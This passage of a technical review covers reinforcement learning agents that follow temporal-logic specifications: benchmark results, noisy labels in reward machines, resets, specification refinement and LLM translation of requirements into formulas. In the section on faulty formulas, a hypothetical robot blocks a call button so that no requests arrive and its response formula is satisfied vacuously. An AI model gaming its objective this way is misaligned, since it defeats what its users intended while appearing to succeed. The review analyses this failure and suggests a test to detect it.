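| DeepLTL | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

LTL2Action's collapse probably depends partly on the choice of formulas. Guo and colleagues (2025) measured a success rate of 0.24 for it on the harder of two sets of grid-world formulas. DeepLTL ran out of time in 27% of its runs on unfamiliar grid-world formulas and violated safety constraints in only 3%. Its successful runs took an average of just 14 of the 75 permitted steps, so the agent seems to have got stuck in the runs that timed out, rather than progressing too slowly.

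Safety was a bigger problem in tasks that never end, which LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings can't handle. When the agent had to keep returning to several places and never touch certain others, it violated the safety requirement in the following shares of runs:

| Method | Grid world | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 56% | 46% | 25% |
| DeepLTL | 37% | 34% | 6% |
| GenZ-LTL | 3% | 4% | 0% |

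GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use a threshold to avoid forbidden places, and Guo and colleagues point out that the right threshold can vary between formulas. Even a violation rate of 4% understates the long-run danger, because the test runs are finite and a small risk that recurs on every round makes an eventual violation certain.

The success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL also fell steadily as the number of letters to visit in order rose from 2 to 10. LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to do worse when each step offered a choice of letters, even though this makes the task itself easier, apparently because their networks had not learned to process the longer formulas. GenZ-LTL had the fewest violations when there were more letters to avoid, but it too completed fewer tasks.

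In the multi-agent tests, robots had to satisfy a joint formula using policies trained for a single robot. A central program chose the shortest path through the automaton and assigned each robot a subgoal. When the robots had separate tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded 80% of the time, DeepLTL 63% and GCRL-LTL 60%. When they had to be in the same region at the same time, the rates were 69%, 51% and 44%. The tests did not account for collisions between robots, and none of the methods could make one robot wait until another had finished part of its work.

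Partial observation lowered success rates and increased violations, both when the agent in the grid world could see only nearby cells and when the robot among the coloured zones had a camera instead of distance sensors. Moving zones and more complicated robots had similar effects.

Zijian Guo, İlker Işık, H. M. Sabbir Ahmad and Wenchao Li developed both SpecRLBench and GenZ-LTL, the method with the best scores on it. They used the other methods' official code, but the environments suit GenZ-LTL. Each observation is already divided into a part that concerns the propositions and a part that doesn't, as GenZ-LTL's simplification requires. The layouts also seem to contain few dead ends, so planning only one subgoal ahead seldom hurts an agent's performance.

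The benchmark has other limits. Its goals are letters and coloured regions, and the arm never has to grasp anything. It tests only five familiar and five unfamiliar formulas for each kind of task, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the methods might fail on others. All the propositions appear in training and the agent receives exact labels, so the results don't apply to new propositions or noisy labels.

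### The cost of ignoring later subgoals

Vaezipoor and colleagues had already described the weakness of pursuing one subgoal at a time. In their example, an agent faces two rooms whose doors lock behind it. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also contains a red square and the other a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent given only its first subgoal, blue, can't reliably choose the right room and succeeds half the time. LTL2Action, which is given the whole formula, learned to succeed every time.

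The warehouse poses a similar problem, since E is slightly easier to reach than X but has no direct path to C. If the success rates are those from the DiRL example and all the routes are equally fast and safe, GenZ-LTL picks E and completes the task about 5% of the time instead of 72%. Switching after a timeout doesn't help, because the robot did reach E. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can report failure on a task that another order of subgoals would have completed. They suggest trying the possible sequences one after another if the environment can be reset.

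GCRL-LTL plans the whole sequence of subgoals but can fail in the same way, because its policy receives only the next proposition. When two places have the same label, the policy can't use later subgoals to choose between them.

### Newer descriptions of the task

To read the whole task, DeepLTL has to build the complete automaton and list all its paths, which becomes impractical for long formulas. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with SemLTL, which constructs an automaton state only when the run reaches it. Each state carries the remaining formula, computed by progression. For a recurring requirement such as Always Eventually X, it also carries a second formula for the current round, Eventually X. When this second formula becomes "true", the automaton registers an accepting visit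 and starts a new round, so the agent can earn rewards on recurring tasks such as patrols.

SemLTL then describes the formula by several numbers, including trueness, which roughly measures how close the formula is to being satisfied. It replaces each temporal part with an independent true-or-false variable and calculates the fraction of combinations that make the formula true. Eventually X ∧ Eventually C has two such variables and is true for one of their four combinations, so its trueness is 0.25. After a visit to X, only Eventually C remains, with a trueness of 0.5. The policy receives the change in trueness that each label would cause, here +0.25 for X. These changes cover only the next step, so further numbers describe how important each label would become after another. In a test much like the one with the locking doors, the agent learned the best policy with these further numbers but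 succeeded only half the time without them.

Abate and colleagues also tested grid-world formulas whose automata averaged 1,072 states. DeepLTL had not chosen its first action after ten minutes. SemLTL constructed about seven states per run and succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 12% for LTL2Action.

StructLTL, from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025), keeps DeepLTL's sequences but describes each step by a Boolean formula instead of a list of labels. A policy that has learned to achieve a and b separately can then use what it has learned about "and" to achieve a ∧ b, which DeepLTL treats as an unrelated goal. *PlatoLTL* (2026) replaces fixed propositions with predicates that take parameters, such as a position, so the number of propositions need not be set before training. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*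 (2026) learns simple movements from demonstrations in CALVIN, a simulated environment for robot manipulation, and uses an automaton to combine them into tasks that never appear in full in the demonstrations.

### A second benchmark

Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, re-implemented six methods in one framework, on the grounds that SpecRLBench's use of each method's original code leaves differences in training and evaluation. Jackermeier and Abate are also the developers of DeepLTL and co-developers of SemLTL and StructLTL, so this benchmark comes from the makers of GenZ-LTL's competitors. The new code trains ten copies of GenZ-LTL in 3.7 minutes instead of 13.4 hours. This made it affordable to use ten training runs per method and 512 test episodes for each formula. The success rates on tasks that can be completed in finite time were:

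| Method | Grid world | Coloured zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | – |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GenZ-LTL, simplified observations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

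GenZ-LTL's lead in SpecRLBench therefore doesn't come only from its authors' own tests. On the arm, however, the lead depends entirely on the simplified observations. These aren't available in the simulated warehouse, where the robot also handles objects, and StructLTL did best there.

Jackermeier and colleagues also tested whether agents plan ahead. In one environment, the agent steps onto one of two one-way conveyor belts, each leading to a different room. It then has to pass a series of points along both belts and finish at a goal that is in only one of the rooms. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded 50% of the time whenever there was at least one point before the goal. The methods that read the whole task generally kept high success rates with up to 32 subgoals.

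In one version of the coloured zones, entering a purple zone removed all the green ones, so the robot had to avoid purple if it would need green later. StructLTL succeeded 92.7% of the time, DeepLTL 83.6%, GenZ-LTL 70.0% and GCRL-LTL 66.9%. SemLTL reached only 67.5% and LTL2Action 44.2%, although both have access to the full task. Seeing the whole formula makes it possible for a policy to plan ahead, but it must still learn to do so.

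A third test added more coloured regions to the arm's environment during training but kept the test formulas the same. Every method except GenZ-LTL with simplified observations got worse as the number of propositions grew. StructLTL was the best of the others with up to nine propositions, then declined sharply. GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of its success rate with eleven propositions. The policy has to learn which part of the observation corresponds to each new proposition, and the simplified observations provide this information in advance. None of the six methods both plans ahead and handles many propositions without hand-written preprocessing.

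### Formulas for several robots

For a team, the automaton grows with the number of robots as well as the length of the formula. If each of ten robots has a task with a four-state automaton, the combined automaton can have 4¹⁰ states, or about a million. *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) avoids constructing this combined automaton. It also adds operators for coordination, which a program can translate into ordinary LTL. For example, "α Req β" means that β must happen before α first does, so a user can require one robot to inspect a room before another enters. The Sync operator requires at least m robots to meet a condition at the same step.

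A central planner builds a tree of partial plans from the possible reach-avoid sequences for each robot's task and each coordination requirement. Each node records how far every task and requirement has progressed. At each iteration, the planner picks a node at random and tries to advance some of the tasks and requirements together, rejecting combinations that conflict. Once it has a complete plan, the robots carry out their subgoals with separately learned policies, such as GenZ-LTL's.

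Guo and colleagues prove that every plan the planner returns satisfies all the requirements, and that if a plan exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the number of iterations grows. The proof covers the plan but not its execution, because the planner doesn't know how the environment behaves and a robot may fail to reach its next subgoal. In navigation tests with formulas not seen in training, SpecMAGIC substantially outperformed earlier methods, and its success rate stayed high as the number of robots increased.

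## What the methods assume about labels, resets and the formula

Most of the methods described so far, including SpecMAGIC's planner, assume that a program can determine at every step which propositions are true. The table lists this and the other main assumptions. "Proofs" means that the methods still run if the assumption doesn't hold, but their guarantees depend on it. "Some" means that only some methods in the family need the assumption.

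| | Reward machines | Infinite-horizon rewards | Quantitative rewards | Subtask decomposition | Shields | Multi-specification policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | yes | yes | yes | yes | for safety | yes |
| Distances to predicates | no | no | yes | some | no | no |
| Resets | yes | most | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Finite state space | proofs | proofs | some | no | most | no |
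| Known horizon | proofs | no | some | no | some | no |
| Dynamics model | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Bounds on transition probabilities | no | proofs | no | no | some | no |

Quantitative rewards require more than labels. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, signal temporal logic requires a real-valued function of the state for every proposition. For "the robot is in X", the obvious function is the distance to X, but there is no obvious function for "the box is sealed". An error in the distance can also make the label wrong, because the proposition is true when the distance passes a threshold.

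Reward machines need a known horizon only if, in every environment, the policy that maximises discounted reward must also be the one that best satisfies the formula. A shield doesn't need resets, but the learner using it usually does. Shields whose model is learned from data may need probability bounds, as do many finite-sample guarantees.

### One false label

Olivieri and colleagues point out that most papers treat the labelling function as a black box, which makes errors more likely. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, the simulator computes the labels from its true state, so they are always correct. On a physical robot, the labels come from sensors or an image classifier.

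Suppose the robot in the toy warehouse must visit X, return to A and then visit E. It goes to E first, and the classifier wrongly reports X as well:

| Move | True label | Reported label | Automaton | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | E | E and X | u₀ to u₁ | 0 |
| E to A | A | A | u₁ to u₂ | 0 |
| A to E | E | E | u₂ to u₃ | 1 |

The robot has never been to X, but it earns as much as it would on the direct route A, X, A, E. Later labels cannot correct the mistake, because the automaton has no transition back to u₀.

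During training, the robot learns the wrong task from such errors. If the classifier falsely reports X on 5% of visits to E, a robot that only moves back and forth between A and E will collect the reward within 100 moves in about 92% of runs. It needs only one false report in its first 49 visits to E (1 − 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.92). After training, a false label causes mistakes even in a policy that learned from correct labels. The false label puts the automaton in u₂ when it should not be there, and the robot then goes to E, which is the right move in u₂.

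A missed label usually does less harm in this task, since the robot only has to visit X again. For the requirement "never enter O", missed labels are dangerous because they hide collisions. False reports of O are a nuisance. If they occur on 0.1% of steps, a safe run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of being counted as a violation.

### Acting on uncertain labels

According to *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), the estimated state of a reward machine can quickly diverge from the true one when labels are unreliable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, illustrate this with a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably distinguish gold from pyrite, a worthless mineral, but it has an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold. They compare three ways to track the machine's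 state:

- The naive method treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least one half. One pyrite cell has an estimate of 0.6, so the robot digs there and takes its worthless load to the depot.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every label as new evidence. If the robot digs k times in a cell with an estimate of 0.3, its belief that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.7ᵏ. This is 0.51 after two attempts and 0.97 after ten. The correct value is still 0.3, because either every attempt in that cell yields gold or none does.
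- Temporal dependency modelling trains a neural network to predict the machine state from the whole history. The network can learn that digging again in the same cell adds no information.

If the agent can observe the full state of the environment, it doesn't in principle need to see the labels, because the states and actions determine them. Li and colleagues prove that when part of the state is hidden, only temporal dependency modelling can always give the right probabilities, even if every method has an ideal estimator.

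In three larger simulated environments, with eight training runs each, temporal dependency modelling did about as well as an agent with the true labels. A recurrent network that ignored the reward machine made little progress. In one environment, the agent had to collect a package without running a red light, and its camera faced forwards. The naive agent often reversed through the junction, so it couldn't see the light and registered no violation. In another, the agent had to make sure that a kitchen was clean. With independent updating, it often stayed in the hall. Each chore had a small probability of being done already, and the method counted this probability again at every step until the kitchen seemed clean.

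All the agents trained on true rewards, so the correct labels are still needed during training, though not afterwards. That is realistic if training takes place in a simulator. Temporal dependency modelling also needs examples with the true machine states (2,000 episodes per environment in these tests) and a new network for each new task. The other two methods can use a general-purpose model. In the traffic environment, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model, labelled images nearly as well as a classifier trained for the purpose.

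### Learning a reward machine from noisy labels

Even an accurate sensor can be unreliable about rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not the robot is at a coffee machine. By Bayes' rule, when the sensor reports one, the probability that it is really there is only

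(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65.

For an office that occupies one cell, the same calculation gives 0.48, so a report is more likely to be false than true.

The Prob-IRM algorithm learns the reward machine from runs while training a policy, instead of starting with a formula. From each run, it draws ten versions of what might really have happened, based on the label probabilities. A logic-based learning program then searches for a simple machine that explains most of these versions. It may leave unlikely versions unexplained, because explaining them would build sensor errors into the machine. The policy receives the probability of each machine state as an input. If the machine's predictions about how episodes end are wrong too often, the algorithm learns a new machine.

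Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks and three water-world tasks. They set sensor confidence, the probability that an event has occurred when its sensor reports it, to 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. On almost every task, Prob-IRM ended up performing close to the level of an agent with a correct hand-written machine, although it took longer to reach that level. The exception was visiting four places in order at 80% confidence, where one set of maps lowered the average. An earlier method that ignores noise did well on most tasks with perfect labels but much worse with noisy ones.

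An 80% confidence level is less noisy than it sounds, because with two coffee machines in 108 cells, reaching it takes a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time. At this level, Prob-IRM performed well when the agent had to visit up to three places in order, but its performance began to decline at four and got drastically worse at five. Error-free examples become rare as tasks get longer. If each of five reports has an 80% chance of being right, all five are right only 33% of the time.

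Prob-IRM also uses independent belief updating, so it has the weakness that Li and colleagues found. If a robot pushes against a wall beside a possible coffee machine for three steps, its belief rises from 0.65 to 0.96 even though it has learned nothing new. The algorithm also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended in success or failure. A human supervisor could supply this information, but the method still needs a reliable judge of the whole task.

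*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) describes a method that learns both the automaton and the propositions from raw observations such as images. The method needs no labelling function, but the task must be defined by the environment's rewards instead of a user's formula.

### Episodes and resets

Most methods train in episodes, with a reset after each. In the four-state example, an agent that tries a₁ ends up in a dead end half the time. Without a reset, it can then never try a₂, and no learning algorithm can prevent this without prior information about the environment. Resets also undo wrong guesses in a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. They can also provide variety, as in the navigation tasks in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, which place the letters or coloured regions at random at the start of each episode.

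In a simulator, resets take almost no time or effort. On a physical robot, someone may have to carry the robot back and return the boxes to their starting positions. One of the grid tasks of Bozkurt and colleagues took 100,000 episodes, which would mean 69 days of resetting at one minute per reset. By comparison, the Baxter robot needed 800 runs to learn to put bread in a toaster.

DiRL works best when the environment can be reset to the middle of a task. Without such resets, each successive subtask takes longer to reach. If the agent completes each of the first three subtasks 80% of the time, only 51% of attempts reach the fourth, and every attempt spends time on the first three.

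The method of Kazemi and colleagues, which resets only the automaton, avoids this drawback. It suits the patrol between X and E, since a robot that has made a mistake can begin another round. It can't handle "never enter O", but a shield could enforce that part separately, as long as the robot can still reach the places it has to visit.

A user can sometimes replace a task that ends with one that continues. For example, the warehouse robot's task could change from "visit X, then C" to "keep visiting X and C". The robot then drives back to X after each delivery, so nobody has to reset it. Most of its deliveries now begin at C rather than at a random point in A, which also changes what it practises.

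### Three ways a formula can be wrong

Even with perfect labels and free resets, the robot can only learn the task that the formula describes. A formula can be faulty in several ways that need different fixes.

A formula such as "eventually the block is at the goal" for the robot arm can be too coarse to learn from. The learner may then never succeed, but a low success rate at least shows that something is wrong.

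A formula can also permit behaviour that the user doesn't want. Suppose that a robot must deliver every object it picks up, and the user writes

Always (pickup ⇒ Eventually deliver).

The robot can satisfy the formula by picking up every object in the building and making one delivery at the end. If the user wanted a delivery after each pickup, the formula has to forbid a second pickup until the first object is delivered. Without that constraint, the success rate may be 100% even if the robot doesn't do what the user wanted.

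Finally, a policy can satisfy a formula trivially. "Whenever a request comes, respond" is

Always (request ⇒ Eventually respond),

which is true of every run without requests. In formal methods this is known as vacuous satisfaction. In reinforcement learning it is more than a curiosity, because the agent may be able to influence whether requests occur. Suppose a robot that answers calls satisfies the formula in 95% of runs, while one that parks in front of the call button satisfies it in all of them. The second policy has the higher satisfaction probability, so a perfect learner would choose it.

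Adding "Eventually request" to the formula isn't a good solution, because a run would then fail if nobody called. The user could forbid the robot from blocking the button, but would have to anticipate the problem. A simple test is to compare the number of requests in runs of the learned policy with the number in runs where the robot stands still in a corner. If the requests have disappeared under the learned policy, its high success rate means little.

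### Refining a coarse formula

AutoSpec, presented at ICLR 2026 in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, deals with formulas that are too coarse. It takes a SPECTRL formula and trains a policy for each edge of its abstract graph with an existing algorithm such as DiRL. If a learned policy's success rate on an edge is below a threshold, AutoSpec records some runs and tries these refinements in order:

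- SeqRefine shrinks the target region to the part around the states that successful runs have reached. It also adds the area where runs became unsafe to the region that the robot must avoid.
- AddRefine looks at the midpoints of successful runs and makes the area around them an intermediate target, so that one long subtask becomes two shorter ones.
- PastRefine separates the start states of successful runs from those of failed runs with a flat boundary, and keeps only the successful side as the start of the subtask.
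- OrRefine looks for a detour. If the robot can't get from X to C directly but the graph has an edge from E to C, it adds an edge from X to E.

AutoSpec keeps the first refinement that raises the success rate above the threshold, then retrains the policies affected.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma prove that every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original. The refinements only make regions smaller or add stops along the way. For a detour, the robot must still obey the original edge's safety condition. It follows that, for any policy π, original formula φ and refined formula φ′,

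J^φ(π) ≥ J^φ′(π),

so a success rate of 60% on the refined task means at least 60% on the original.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy for φ′ is also the best for φ. For example, AutoSpec might exclude a part of X that no run has reached yet, even if that part is closest to the door to C. AutoSpec also can't repair a formula that is too strict, because a refinement never accepts a run that the original rejects. Unwanted behaviour that counts as a success, such as the robot gathering every object before making one delivery, doesn't prompt a refinement.

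In a building with 100 rooms, the task was to pass through three intermediate stages, two of which offered a choice of regions, and then reach a goal. AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from almost 0% to about 60%, and from about 20% to about 60% when the walls and regions were placed at random. Training and evaluation took 390 seconds on average with AutoSpec, compared with 240 without it.

Ambadkar and colleagues also built small environments around particular faults. With a target region that included a trap, SeqRefine raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. On a long route through several rooms, adding an intermediate target raised the rate from 20% to 90%. In a test where the goal was unreachable from part of the starting region, PastRefine excluded that part and raised the rate from 40% to 80%. However, the robot will still fail if the environment can place it in the excluded part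 and does so.

AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. It failed on the 100-room task when combined with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its training over many edges at once, because several edges had no successful runs. No algorithm can find a sound refinement in every case where one exists, because the problem is undecidable for general continuous environments.

### Learning a formula by asking about runs

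Users who can't write a formula may still recognise whether a run is acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such judgements to find the formula. Their program works as follows:

1. The user labels a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists all LTLf formulas up to a given size that agree with these labels and takes the smallest as its hypothesis.
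3. It compares the hypothesis with another formula on the list and constructs a run on which the two disagree.
4. The user labels this run. The program deletes every formula that disagrees with the label and repeats the comparison until it can't distinguish the hypothesis from any remaining formula.

For the pickup task, the hypothesis at one stage was that every pickup needs a later delivery. Another formula also ruled out a second pickup before the delivery. The program therefore showed the user the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", which satisfies only the first formula. The user rejected the run, which eliminated that formula.

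Roy and Huang prove that this procedure finds a formula equivalent to the intended one if the class it searches contains the intended formula. In tests with 36 target formulas and five trials for each, it succeeded every time. It needed 16.2 labels on average when it could query any sequence of events, and 12.5 when it could query only sequences that were possible in a given environment. For the largest targets, the search covered up to 5.1 million formulas and took about eight seconds.

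The user was a program that never made mistakes. The search also assumed that the size of the target formula was known to within one symbol. When the size limit was increased from eight to nine, one search grew to 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB of memory. The method could therefore learn "deliver after every pickup" but not a specification with dozens of conditions.

The program can also request hints, such as "something required is missing". When it used hints to narrow the search, correct ones reduced the number of labels by up to 16%, but incorrect ones lowered the success rate to between 54% and 74% because they could exclude the right formula. Incorrect hints did not cause this drop when the program used hints only to decide which formulas to compare first.

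Testing the learned formula on random runs is a poor substitute for the full comparison. In a faster version that compared only three formulas at a time, 135 of the searches in the environments ended with a wrong formula, and a test on up to 300 random runs exposed only 21 of them. In the other cases, the learned formula and the target disagreed on at most 0.2% of random runs. But a reinforcement learning algorithm does not choose runs at random, so if one of those rare runs is an easy way to satisfy the wrong formula, the algorithm may find it and repeat it every time.

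A formula learned in one environment may also be wrong in another. In the simulated taxi test, "eventually deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" were equivalent because the taxi could not deliver a passenger it had not picked up. In an environment that allowed delivery without pickup, only the second formula would require the pickup.

### Formulas written by language models

A user can also describe the task in ordinary language and have a language model write the formula. Most studies count a translation as correct only if it is true of exactly the same runs as a reference formula.

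Language models get the syntax right much more often than the meaning. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), more than 90% of the LTL formulas they write are syntactically valid, but no study has reported an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements (44%) from two aerospace systems. One incorrect formula required an output to be set immediately on entering a mode, which the original text did not.

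*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system built for the purpose, whose formulas were valid 93.7% of the time but had the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. On the same test, with five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 14.7% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%. Both models date from 2024, so these figures don't show what current models can do. *NeuroNL2LTL* also reports that most of the system's formulas were satisfiable and non-trivial. Checking for this can catch a formula that no run or every run satisfies, but it can't catch the request formula, because some runs violate that formula and it becomes trivial only when the robot prevents requests.

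The length of a description is a poor guide to how hard it is to translate into a formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested 1,475 formulas and found that success fell with larger formulas, larger automata and more deeply nested temporal operators, while sentence length had a less consistent effect. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the apparent complexity of a requirement did not fully determine how hard it was to translate. All the models correctly translated one requirement that the paper had rated hard. One wrong formula looked like an ordinary condition-and-response rule but did not mean what the requirement said.

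The model also has to connect words to the right propositions, for example "the loading bay" to region C. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports a severe drop in accuracy when the task includes this step. The paper also introduces a benchmark with runs that should and should not satisfy each formula, so a translation system can test its own output without a human.

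Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, note that many recent translators rely on the most powerful language models, most of which are proprietary cloud services or too large for a single computer. A robot may not have a connection to the cloud, so they replaced text generation with a small classifier. It builds the formula from the outside in by choosing one symbol for each open position. Suppose that a robot at street 5 must from then on avoid parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. The classifier chooses "always", then "implies", then "street 5" and "until", and so on, which gives

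Always (street5 ⇒ (¬lot2 Until house4)).

Every result is a valid formula, but a wrong choice at one level affects all the levels below it. On three benchmarks, the classifiers were at least as accurate as the best language models that could run locally, and used as little as a tenth of the time and energy. On a mining rover benchmark, they made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model trained on the same data.

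These error rates also apply to a reward machine compiled from such a formula. If the formula is wrong, the policy might satisfy it in 98% of test runs and still do the wrong task, because training and testing use the same formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends splitting requirements into smaller parts or asking the user to resolve ambiguities. Roy and Huang's method suggests a way to ask. If a model gives two different translations of "deliver everything you pick up", a program can find a run that satisfies only one of them, and the user only has to say whether that run is acceptable.
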